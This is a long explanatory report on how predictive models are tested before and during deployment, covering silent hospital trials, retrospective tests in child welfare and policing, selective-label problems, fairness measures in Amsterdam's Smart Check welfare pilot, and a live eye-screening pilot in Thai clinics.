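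McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues silently tested a model for 13 months at the University Hospital of Zurich (*From prediction to practice*, 2026). It predicted which outpatients would miss an MRI appointment or cancel with less than two days' notice. In New York, Shamout, Shen and colleagues silently ran a model that used chest X-rays to predict whether an emergency patient would die, need a breathing tube or enter intensive care within 96 hours (*An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 2021).

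| Tool | Live cases | AUROC on past cases | AUROC in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal blood tests, Stanford (12 models) | 5,234 to 18,982 patients per type of test | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Missed MRI appointments, Zurich | 5,882 appointments | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| COVID-19 deterioration, New York | 375 X-ray exams | 0.75 | 0.72 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so even a small fall can remove much of a weak model's advantage. The Zurich model started 0.15 above guessing and lost more than a quarter of that margin. Stanford's potassium model fell from 0.67 to 0.60, losing about two fifths of its margin.

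The New York result is the least certain. Only 38 of the 375 exams preceded a deterioration, and the confidence interval for the live AUROC ran from 0.62 to 0.80, so the model may have performed as well as before or become nearly useless. The team also ran the silent trial on a preliminary version that used only X-rays. The final system, which added blood tests and vital signs and had an AUROC of 0.79 on past cases, did not go through the trial.

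### Faults that only live data reveals

A model can do worse on live cases because the patients have changed or because the data reach it by a different route. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) gives a way to separate the two causes. After a silent trial, researchers return to the database they used for development and extract the records for the same months as the trial. They then have three measures of performance: P_old on the original test data, P_rerun on the development database's version of the trial period, and P_live on the data the model actually received. The total loss splits into two parts:

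P_old − P_live = (P_old − P_rerun) + (P_rerun − P_live)

The first part is the effect of time, since only the period differs. The second is the effect of the route, since the period is the same.

In Toronto, the image-only model had an AUROC of 0.90 on past images, 0.50 on the trial images as they arrived, and 0.84 on those images after the team re-saved them in the old format. By a rough calculation, the file format accounts for 0.34 of the 0.40 lost, and changes in the patients account for at most 0.06.

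In New York, the patients seem to have changed. Patients deteriorated after 20.3% of exams in the earlier test data and 10.1% in the silent trial. Deaths fell from 43% to 18% of bad outcomes, and admission to intensive care became the most common one. Shamout and colleagues suggest that the patient population and treatment guidelines changed as the pandemic went on.

At the Zurich hospital, prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments in the development years to 5% during the silent test. In the earlier years, 13–15% of appointments had no recorded reason, and the model had learned that these patients were more likely to miss their appointments. That share later fell to 5–6%, so one of the model's best predictors applied to far fewer patients.

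Developers can often detect the effect of time on a model's performance without a silent trial. The Zurich team chose its test cases at random from all the years between 2015 and 2021, so any trend over time was spread evenly across the training and test data. Holding back the most recent year for testing might have revealed part of the loss before the model ran on live appointments. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that Duke Health's innovation team, when it can, tests models on a more recent group of patients before starting silent mode.

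Faults in how data reaches a model are much harder to find when testing on old records. Corbin and colleagues at Stanford trained their models on a research database that is several processing steps away from the system doctors use. Some information that the database showed as available at the time of an order was not available in the live system, and some fields did not match exactly between the two. The researchers found that the models did better when more of their inputs were present, and suggest that a live model could be set to make no prediction when too many are missing.

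A silent trial can also reveal that developers selected their past cases using information that isn't available when the model makes a prediction. Suppose they drop every patient who went home within a day, because those records are short. In live use, nobody can yet tell which patients those will be, so the model has to score them too, even though the past cases included no one like them. Corbin and colleagues say this kind of error is common when developers select past cases by their outcome.

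Some data faults can be found by checking old records before a silent test begins. The Zurich hospital's scheduling system stored a log of status changes, not a record of who had attended, and the team's first attempt to reconstruct appointments from it was only 59% accurate. The researchers raised this to 99.7% by comparing the results with 329 appointments they had looked up by hand. Other faults appear only when the whole system is running. *From compute to care*, an account of a hospital early-warning system, reports that a silent period and a phased launch exposed unforeseen problems in the models and data feeds, which led to numerous updates before launch.

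### What researchers measure in silent trials

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* by a team led from Adelaide University, searched for silent trials reported between 2015 and 2025. Of 891 articles, 75 met its criteria. The overwhelming majority reported technical measures such as the AUROC or the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against the judgment of clinicians on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The reviewers also found less discussion of the tools' users and how they would interact with the tools.

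*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model silently predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. The researchers focused on technical measures, namely accuracy, precision, sensitivity and a score that combines the last two. Those figures are useful, but a ward manager would also want to know whether a prediction made at admission was early enough to change plans.

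Checking a model against clinical judgement takes more work than checking it against a formal definition. *From bytes to bedside*, by Lane, Gane and colleagues, describes a silent trial of a sepsis alert in Queensland, Australia, in which two senior doctors assessed each case. The doctors did not know the model's prediction or whether the case met the formal definition of sepsis, and a further process settled their disagreements. The trial identified common situations in which the alert might be wrong. It also showed that the formal definition caused problems when researchers applied it automatically to large numbers of records. If they had compared the model with the definition alone, they would have counted some of those problems as the model's errors or successes.

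Kwong's team gave users and subgroups more attention than most teams did. Clinicians, nurse practitioners and patient representatives helped design the screen, and first-time users took less than a minute on average to get a prediction. The team also surveyed families. Of the 44 who answered, 34 said that knowing whether their child would need surgery mattered most to them, and about two thirds supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with a doctor. The questionnaire was short and had not been formally validated, but the hospital learned from it what it would have to explain to parents.

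Even a respectable trial may establish little about how a model performs in subgroups. Sensitivity was above 90% for every sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal area with obstructed kidneys. It was 100% for girls, but the second silent trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. By the formula for rare harms given earlier, a model that missed 39% of such kidneys would still have a 5% chance of detecting all six. Specificity also varied. Kwong and colleagues write that it exceeded 50% in every group, but their table gives 48% for children with swelling only on the left.

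The published trials may also not represent what hospitals do. A hospital that routinely runs every new model silently has little reason to write each one up, and a team whose model failed may have even less. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly at how clinical AI performs after development, but they used narrower criteria and found only 18 studies. The direct evidence from live use came mostly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology.

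### The argument over making silent trials mandatory

Several of the Toronto kidney researchers now belong to the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group that is writing guidance on silent trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's argument that hospitals lack evidence of how a tool performs on their own patients and systems, and that a silent trial can supply it without affecting care. The trial can also help a hospital choose an alert threshold, check that data stay secure and compare error rates between local groups.

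Melissa McCradden, who leads the group, wants silent trials to be a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), she argues that many models fail in real settings and that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. The Toronto model strengthens her case because it failed in the hospital that built it. Kwong's team also points to the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals had adopted before outside researchers found that it predicted sepsis poorly.

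One objection to shadow trials is the cost of staff. Stanford, a large university hospital, paid less than $300 for five weeks of cloud services for all 12 models, but it also needed engineers, data scientists, specialists in the records system and security staff. Small rural hospitals may be unable to employ such a team. If every hospital had to run its own trial, smaller ones might go without useful tools or rely on the vendor's testing.

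Small hospitals also face the longest delays. Toronto's first silent trial took about five months to collect data on 136 obstructed kidneys, and a hospital with a tenth of the patients would need more than four years. If the tool is good, patients go without its benefit during that time, and the results may be out of date by the end because the hospital's patients and equipment have changed. In Zurich, for example, prostate scans had risen to nearly 10% of appointments within nine months of the silent test ending.

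The delay is also easier to justify for the kidney model, where a wrong prediction could lead to a painful test on an infant, than for the Zurich tool, where it led to an unnecessary phone call. Once the data feed worked, the Zurich team could probably have gone straight to a randomised trial of the calls and learned more in the same time.

Silent trials also raise a problem of consent, because patients usually do not know they are in one. The ethics board in New York waived consent because it judged that the study posed no more than minimal risk. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies in the United States are likely to qualify for a faster review in most cases. The ethics board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device, which would bring further oversight. The argument for a waiver is strong as long as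 the predictions stay hidden. Asking everyone for consent would also distort the trial if those who refused differed from those who agreed. But a third of the Toronto families who answered had doubts about AI in their care, and a notice in the waiting room would at least tell such families about the trial.

A silent tool may flag a patient as being in danger when the doctors have noticed nothing, but at the start of a trial that flag may be worthless. In Toronto's first trial, 387 of the 523 flags were wrong, and the other 136 were right only because the model flagged everyone. Acting on the flags would have exposed healthy children to invasive tests.

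Researchers who scan volunteers' brains face a similar question when they come across a possible tumour. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* argues that the duty of easy rescue does not require researchers to search for and report such findings. That duty applies when a person can prevent serious harm with little sacrifice, but ruling out false alarms takes resources, false alarms burden volunteers, and even a correct finding may not help the person. *A Just Standard* adds that a data scientist who uses scans to train an algorithm probably lacks the expertise to recognise an abnormality. It also warns that leaving each case to individual judgement would lead to different decisions about similar people.

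These arguments are weaker on a hospital ward. A nurse is already nearby, and checking a patient's pulse and breathing takes a few minutes, so the rescue may be easy. But each warning that researchers pass on changes the outcome they are trying to measure.

A hospital can store the predictions unread until the outcomes are known. Researchers then never have to decide whether to act on a warning, but the patient gets no benefit from it. It might be better for a clinician outside the research team to review the most extreme scores, under rules agreed before the trial, and for the analysis to count those patients separately. Withholding warnings becomes harder to defend the longer a trial runs and the more often they prove right. The same problem arises when a later trial withholds alerts for its control group.

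On balance, a silent trial is worth running wherever a wrong output could lead to serious harm, but a law that merely required one would achieve little at present. Adelaide University notes that no formal guidelines exist on how to conduct one. The New York test would presumably have satisfied such a law, even though its result was compatible with anything from no loss of accuracy to a nearly useless model. A rule would need to specify how many true cases the trial must include and which groups it must examine. It would also need to require a minimum performance for the model to proceed, fixed before anyone sees the results.

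### Which harms the trials found

These trials were best at detecting one of the five kinds of harm, technical failure on live data. The Toronto trial is the clearest case of a stage revealing a harm, because the team found the fault before any doctor relied on the model and then repaired it. The teams at Stanford and Zurich found smaller losses in performance, also before anyone acted on a prediction.

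A silent trial can show whether an AI tool makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others, since researchers can compare the groups once they know the outcomes. But they need far more cases than most trials collect, as the example of the six kidneys in girls shows. They also need records of which group each patient belongs to, and the Toronto hospital has none on race or ethnicity.

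*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using silent trials to estimate how often alerts will fire, which can give some warning of overload. Staff don't see the output during a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether they would respond to it badly.

The shadow trials also could not test the action that follows a prediction. In 2023 the Zurich team moved from silent testing to a live trial in which a staff member phoned high-risk patients to remind them of their appointments. Of the 274 patients in the group to be called, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of the 460 who got no call. The comparison was not fully random, because high-risk patients identified on days without calls all went into the second group. There was no sign that the calls reduced missed appointments, although the results do not rule out a reduction as large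 as perhaps 6 percentage points.

Only 158 of the 274 patients answered the phone. Their no-show rate was 18.4%, compared with 26.7% for those who did not answer. This is weak evidence that the calls worked because, as McMahon and colleagues point out, people who answer the phone may also be more likely to keep appointments. The thirteen months of silent testing had measured how well the model ranked patients, so the results could not have shown that the reminders would make no measurable difference.

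Silent trials can show only some of the effects that appear at scale or over time. A long trial can track gradual changes in patients and records, as Zurich's did, but it cannot reveal changes that the tool itself will cause. If doctors used Stanford's models to skip blood tests with predictable results, those results would be missing from the records, leaving only the hardest cases to predict for checking the models.

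## Tests on past cases and shadow runs in child welfare and policing

Three prediction projects in child welfare and policing ran into problems before any social worker or police officer acted on a score. They were a set of research models for English councils, a risk score for children in Los Angeles, and a model to predict who would commit serious violence in two English police areas. All three were tested on past cases rather than in shadow runs.

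### A pass mark for English children's services

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, worked with four English councils to test whether machine learning could identify children whose cases would later become more serious. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) describes the design. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, such as whether the council would take a child into care within a year of an assessment. The researchers built 24 models, some of which also used the text of social workers' reports, and tested them on cases outside the training data.

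Before starting the analysis, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 on a measure called average precision. An evaluator ranks the children by score, works down the list, and at each true case records what share of the children so far were true cases. Average precision is the average of those shares. Suppose 3 of 60 children are true cases and a model ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th. The shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, which average 0.60. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.95. Ranking the children at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of true cases, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes in the study.

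None of the 24 models passed. Ten had an AUROC above 0.65, but the researchers said this was easy to achieve because it mostly reflected the many children who were not at risk. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that the models missed four out of five at-risk children on average, and that six in ten of their flags were wrong. Among 1,000 children of whom 50 were at risk, the models would flag about 25, 10 of them correctly, and miss 40 who were at risk. Adding text from reports helped some models and hurt others. Michael Sanders, who ran the organisation, thought that staff turnover and new ways of working had made the text unreliable for prediction.

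The pass mark was arguably too strict. The invented ranking above would fail it, even though a team with time for ten visits would reach all three children. Four correct flags in ten is also much better than guessing when so few children are true cases. But the models would have advised social workers who already knew something about the family, and a pass mark cannot show whether the models would have added anything. The researchers also feared that a low score might discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

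No council or ministry had to act on the result. Sanders said anyone who claimed such tools worked should now publish the evidence. The Department for Education replied that it expected more councils to adopt machine learning in the coming years. Hackney council in London had already dropped a commercial profiling system in late 2019 because it had not delivered the expected benefits.

### Project AURA in Los Angeles

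The Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services tried to predict much rarer events. It developed a score called AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment) with the software company SAS. According to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Uncharted Waters*, the project tracked child deaths, near-deaths and "critical incidents" in 2011 and 2012.

The test ended in October 2014. *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making® and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (Nash, 2017) reports that the tool correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk but also gave high scores to 3,829 false positives, so about 4% of its flags were right.

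Michael Nash, a retired judge who headed the county's Office of Child Protection, addressed his May 2017 memo to the county's elected supervisors. They had asked for a report on risk assessment after the death of an 11-year-old boy whose family the department had investigated four times. Nash warned that so many false positives could overwhelm the department. He also objected that SAS kept the model closed, so nobody could see how it calculated scores. The department had abandoned AURA by then.

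Whether 171 out of 4,000 is a bad result depends on what a flag would have led to. A child with a 4% chance of death or serious harm is in considerable danger, even though 96 of every 100 such children count as errors in the test. If each flag had led a supervisor to reread the file, the county could perhaps have coped, since it received 220,000 reports of abuse in a single year. If each had led to an investigation or a removal, thousands of families would have suffered for very little benefit. Nash does not say how many children the tool scored or how many tragedies it missed, so the tool's sensitivity and specificity are unknown.

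The county later started using predictive modeling again, with a different model. *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (Los Angeles County DCFS, 2022) describes a live pilot that began in three offices in August 2021. The department later reported that the pilot had significantly improved child safety (Los Angeles County DCFS, 2024).

### The Most Serious Violence model

The National Data Analytics Solution was a project led by West Midlands Police and funded by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its Most Serious Violence model scored people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. The project's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes training the model on data from before 2014 and testing it on data from 2015 and 2016. Of the people it rated as high risk, 54%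 in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire appeared to go on to commit such an offence. The team called the model nearly ready for use.

An outside committee advises the force on projects of this kind. The minutes of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2019) show that almost all members thought 54% was very low. They asked how many of the flagged people the police already considered high risk, what officers would do with the list, and what would happen to people flagged by mistake. The committee voted unanimously to ask for more information.

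According to the minutes, nobody asked whether 54% was implausibly high. The data covered about 2.4 million people, of whom roughly 1,300 committed a first offence of this kind. A random list of 100 people would contain 0.05 future offenders on average, while the model's list appeared to contain 54, about a thousand times as many.

In March 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee that its developers had found a coding error in the definition of the training data while preparing the model for live use. They could not predict a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision" from the data available. The team had followed good practice by testing the model on later years, but the tests did not reveal the error, presumably because the same faulty definition affected the test data.

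The team then tried dropping parts of the target, compared five versions and chose the one with the highest precision. That version predicted any serious violence, with or without a weapon, by first-time or repeat offenders. In its July submission, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) withdrew the 54% and 74% figures and proposed using the new model to narrow down lists that police forces already made. It tested this on a reconstruction of one such list, from a West Midlands operation against knife crime.

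| | People | Committed serious violence within two years | Used a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole police list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| Also rated elevated risk by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Not rated elevated risk by the model | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

The gap between 45% and 31% could easily be due to chance with so few people. An officer who focused on the 29 would also have missed 11 of the 24 who went on to commit serious violence. The team described the figures as preliminary and said the model was not ready for use.

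The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) unanimously advised rejecting the project. It said the team had not explained how the model improved on existing decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, or how the police would avoid injustice to young people. The committee had raised these concerns more than once. At the same meeting, it supported a model for finding modern slavery, subject to minor changes. In a paper for the committee's November 2021 meeting, the National Data Analytics Solution (2022) described the violence model as paused.

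### When the outcome is an official decision

The English models predicted protection plans, entries into care and referrals, which all depend on officials' decisions, whereas a hospital can usually tell from its own records whether a patient's heart stopped. A model can score well on such a test by learning which families social workers tend to act on, even if those are not the families where children are in most danger. The test also counts a flag as wrong if the child is being abused but the council never finds out. Some of the six in ten "wrong" flags in the English study may have been of this kind.

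The police model had a similar problem, because its first version counted people as offenders only if the police had charged them. A prediction counted as a false positive if the person stabbed a stranger but was never caught, and as a success if the person was wrongly charged. The team left out ethnicity, gender, location and stop-and-search data to reduce bias. But it kept the number of intelligence reports that mentioned a person, and people whom the police watch closely are probably more likely both to appear in those reports and to be charged.

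Nash's memo shows how far official findings can diverge from what happens to children. His office analyzed child deaths and other serious incidents after investigations between 2012 and 2016. The department had not substantiated the allegation of abuse or neglect in 167 of the deaths, and had substantiated it in 99. A model trained to predict substantiated abuse would have learned to treat the larger group as safe. Unsubstantiated cases may be more common rather than more dangerous, but a model could predict substantiation perfectly and still miss most of the deaths.

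AURA largely avoided this problem, because a child's death normally enters the records whatever a social worker decided earlier. But deaths and near-deaths are very rare, so developers in child welfare often have to choose between a common outcome that officials' decisions help to create and a serious one that is very hard to predict.

### Selective labels

Past decisions also determine which outcomes researchers can observe. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that in child protection, some outcomes, such as a move to foster care,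 appear only for families the agency chose to investigate.

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports, half of them about families with a long history of agency contact. In each half, one child in ten is being harmed. Staff investigate most of the reports about families with a long history and few of the other reports, and an investigation always finds any harm.

| | Long history | Little history | Everyone |
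|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Children being harmed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Reports investigated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harm found | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harm never seen | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If the developers count every uninvestigated child as safe, a long history appears to quadruple the risk. A model that flags families with a long history then catches 40 of the 50 recorded cases, a sensitivity of 80%, and has an AUROC of 0.66. These scores are inflated because the model repeats the agency's past choices about whom to investigate. It actually catches 50 of 100 harmed children, and its true AUROC is 0.50.

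The developers could instead use only the investigated reports. That works in this example, where investigations find harm in 10% of cases in both groups, but only if staff chose which reports to investigate at random within each group, and they probably did not. Suppose they heard something worrying in certain calls about little-known families, and their 100 investigations of those families included 30 of the 50 harmed children. The records would then show harm in 30% of those investigations, compared with 10% for families with a long history. This would reverse the bias, making little-known families look riskier, and the developers could not detect it from the records.

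In the original table, staff never looked at 400 of the 500 little-known families and found harm in 10 of the other 100. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% (10 in 500) to 82% (410 in 500). Current methods still have this limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers when decision-makers know things that the records leave out. A single answer requires assuming that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing, and that every type of case had some chance of selection.

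### Partial remedies

One remedy is to compare strict officials with lenient ones. If reports reach staff more or less at random, each person handles a similar mix. Suppose a lenient screener investigates 500 of 1,000 reports and finds harm in 70, while a strict one investigates 800 of a similar 1,000 and finds harm in 90. If the strict screener investigates everything the lenient one would and 300 reports more, those extra reports contain about 20 cases of harm, or 7%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach formally. The approach provides no information about harm in the 200 reports that even the strict screener dismissed.

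De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If many experienced staff would all dismiss a certain kind of report, developers treat those reports as safe. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a related method in simulations of selective labels, and finds that it beats the alternatives in every case except its known failure mode. The danger is that all the staff could make the same mistake. In the hotline example, they might wrongly agree that families with little history are safe, and the method would build that mistake into the model.

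A shadow run would not solve the problem by itself, because an agency that hid the scores and handled reports as usual would still see outcomes only for the families it investigated. It could investigate a random sample of the reports it would normally dismiss, but that would mean investigating innocent families largely for research. A less intrusive option is to have experienced social workers read a sample of dismissed reports without seeing the scores, much as senior doctors reviewed cases in the Queensland sepsis trial. Their judgement would still depend on what the caller had reported.

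Time is another obstacle. Unlike a ward alert, the violence model predicted offences over two years, so even a short shadow run would take more than two years to produce a full result. Officials may also find it unacceptable to watch without intervening when a hidden score marks a child as in danger, and a New Zealand minister halted a planned study partly for this reason. A much shorter run could still be useful for checking the data feed and the number of flags.

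### The test or the review

In England and Los Angeles, the test results alone showed a serious problem, although the Los Angeles department also objected to the closed model. In the West Midlands, the committee clearly mattered, but it did not find the coding error. A committee that reads a briefing note and never sees the code has little chance of finding such an error. An evaluator from the project's delivery partner, who had not worked on the model, reviewed its methods and results and also missed the error. The developers found it when they began preparing for live use.

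After discovering the error, the team continued the project and looked for a version of the target that gave better figures. In doing so, it lost sight of the original purpose of reaching people before their first serious offence. It acknowledged that many of the highest-risk people under the new definition had already had considerable contact with the police. The English researchers had guarded against such drift by fixing their pass mark before they saw any results. The police project had no pass mark, so the committee had to keep asking what level of accuracy would be enough.

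The committee's most useful request was probably in November 2019, when it asked for evidence that the model improved on existing methods. The comparison with the police list came eight months later and was weak. Without that request, the discussion might have stayed on whether the model beat random selection, which is an easy standard to meet.

A team willing to accept a bad result may not need outside pressure to drop an idea that fails. At the July 2020 meeting, the West Midlands force's own data lab reported that it had tried to predict violence from reports of community tension, found no usable link and dropped the idea. The committee praised the lab and had nothing to decide. Independent review matters more when a team has already invested heavily in a model and told its funders it is nearly ready.

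The committee can only advise, and the police and crime commissioner and the chief constable make the decision. *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* notes that the committee publishes its papers and minutes, so outsiders can follow the violence model from the first accuracy claim to the withdrawn figures and the vote against it. In December 2025 West Midlands Police reported having four machine learning models in use, and referred a member of the public who had asked about its projects to those papers and minutes.

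## Small live pilots

The West Midlands violence model never influenced a police decision, but Amsterdam used Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, in a live pilot for a few months in 2023. The city had already tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Both the test and the pilot suggested that the model treated people unfairly, but they pointed to opposite groups.

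### Smart Check before the pilot

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, so that investigators would handle fewer cases and find errors in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

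The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not nationality, gender or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model turned these facts into a risk score and sent applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation. The developers had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

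For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city checked its caseworkers in the same way and found the reverse pattern, with caseworkers wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Few agencies measure the bias of the process they intend to replace. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test even its fraud model for bias.

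### Fairness measures in conflict

Amsterdam judged fairness by the false positive share because it wanted unjustified investigations to burden every group equally. Other measures give different results. Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share (wrong flags among everyone in the group) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
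| False positive rate (wrong flags among the group's non-cases) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags among the group's flags) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

By the false discovery rate, the model was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A team can't simply fix each measure in turn, because they are linked:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

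A group's false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, which for Dutch applicants is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. Two groups can therefore have the same false positive share and the same false discovery rate only if the model flags the same share of each, or never flags anyone wrongly. The published rates imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the model flagged 34.6% of each group and 39.6% of the flags were wrong, the groups would be equal on all three measures but not on sensitivity. The model would catch 44% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation but only 35% of the non-Dutch ones.

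Even the 47% and 60% figures are uncertain. The city admitted that its staff had used subjective judgement to decide which cases deserved investigation. If they were harder on foreign applicants, that prejudice is in the data, and none of the four measures can detect it.

The team tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which means making some past cases count more than others in training. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants deserved investigation. Each Western case that deserved investigation would count as 1.25 cases and each such non-Western case as 0.83, with the two weights swapped for cases that didn't deserve it. The rate would then be 50% in both groups, which should make the model less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of error.

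On the test data this mostly worked. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and in internal tests the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not examined the gap for parents, which Lighthouse Reports found later.

### The live pilot

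The model began screening real applications in the spring or summer of 2023 and processed nearly 1,600 of them. The Pulitzer Center says officials set the start for March, while openresearch.amsterdam and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* give April, and Lighthouse Reports gives June.

The bias had reversed. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been.

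The extra investigations have a fairly simple explanation. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. Suppose the true rates were 50% in training and 7% in live use. A score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44 in the training data. Adjusting for the lower rate gives

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a 56% chance of being true cases, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low, and says that raising it could have solved this problem.

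The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. This may be why openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive, while Lighthouse Reports describes new biases. The two also disagree about performance, since openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to do better than the old method and reduced false positives.

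### The missing comparison

The pilot could not settle either disagreement because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The Pulitzer Center reported instead that a human reviewed each application at the same time. According to the Algorithm Register, an employee checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating, which may reconcile the two accounts. This check is a useful safeguard for applicants, but it doesn't show which applications a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

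Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in the earlier test. The women who applied in 2023 may therefore have been no worse off with Smart Check than without it, or even better off. Comparing the pilot with the earlier caseworker figures doesn't show whether they were, because the applicants or the investigators' standards could have changed in the meantime.

The city could easily have kept a comparison group. Its caseworkers already knew how to screen applications, so it could have randomly assigned half the applications to them and half to the model. Both halves would have had the same investigators in the same months. A difference in wrong flags or in the number of investigations would then have been much easier to attribute to the model.

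Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. But Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended in early November 2023 that the city stop, arguing that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot later that month. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already called for an end to the project in March 2022, objecting that the data processing was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

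The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The pilot revealed possible harms early enough to affect the decision. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it also meant returning to a process that the city had found to be biased. Groot Wassink's decision not to expand the tool is easier to defend on the grounds that the tool was unproven than on the grounds that caseworkers were fairer.

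### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Smart Check's pilot mainly counted errors, but a live pilot can also reveal harms that error counts don't include. Google learned this when it introduced an eye-screening system in Thailand. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019 (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). Nurses there had previously sent photographs to specialists and waited weeks for an answer, but the system could respond during the same visit.

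In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images and the system rejected 393 of them, or 21%, as too poor to grade. The developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong results. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so their photographs often fell below that standard. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that looked healthy to them.

The study's rules required patients to see a specialist if the system couldn't grade their image. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day without pay, although nothing suggested that they were ill. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining for this reason, so the people who did join may have been those who could travel most easily.

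The system also needed an internet connection to upload each photograph. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 people that day instead of 200. The outage, which was unrelated to the model's accuracy, affected patients who had queued since early morning.

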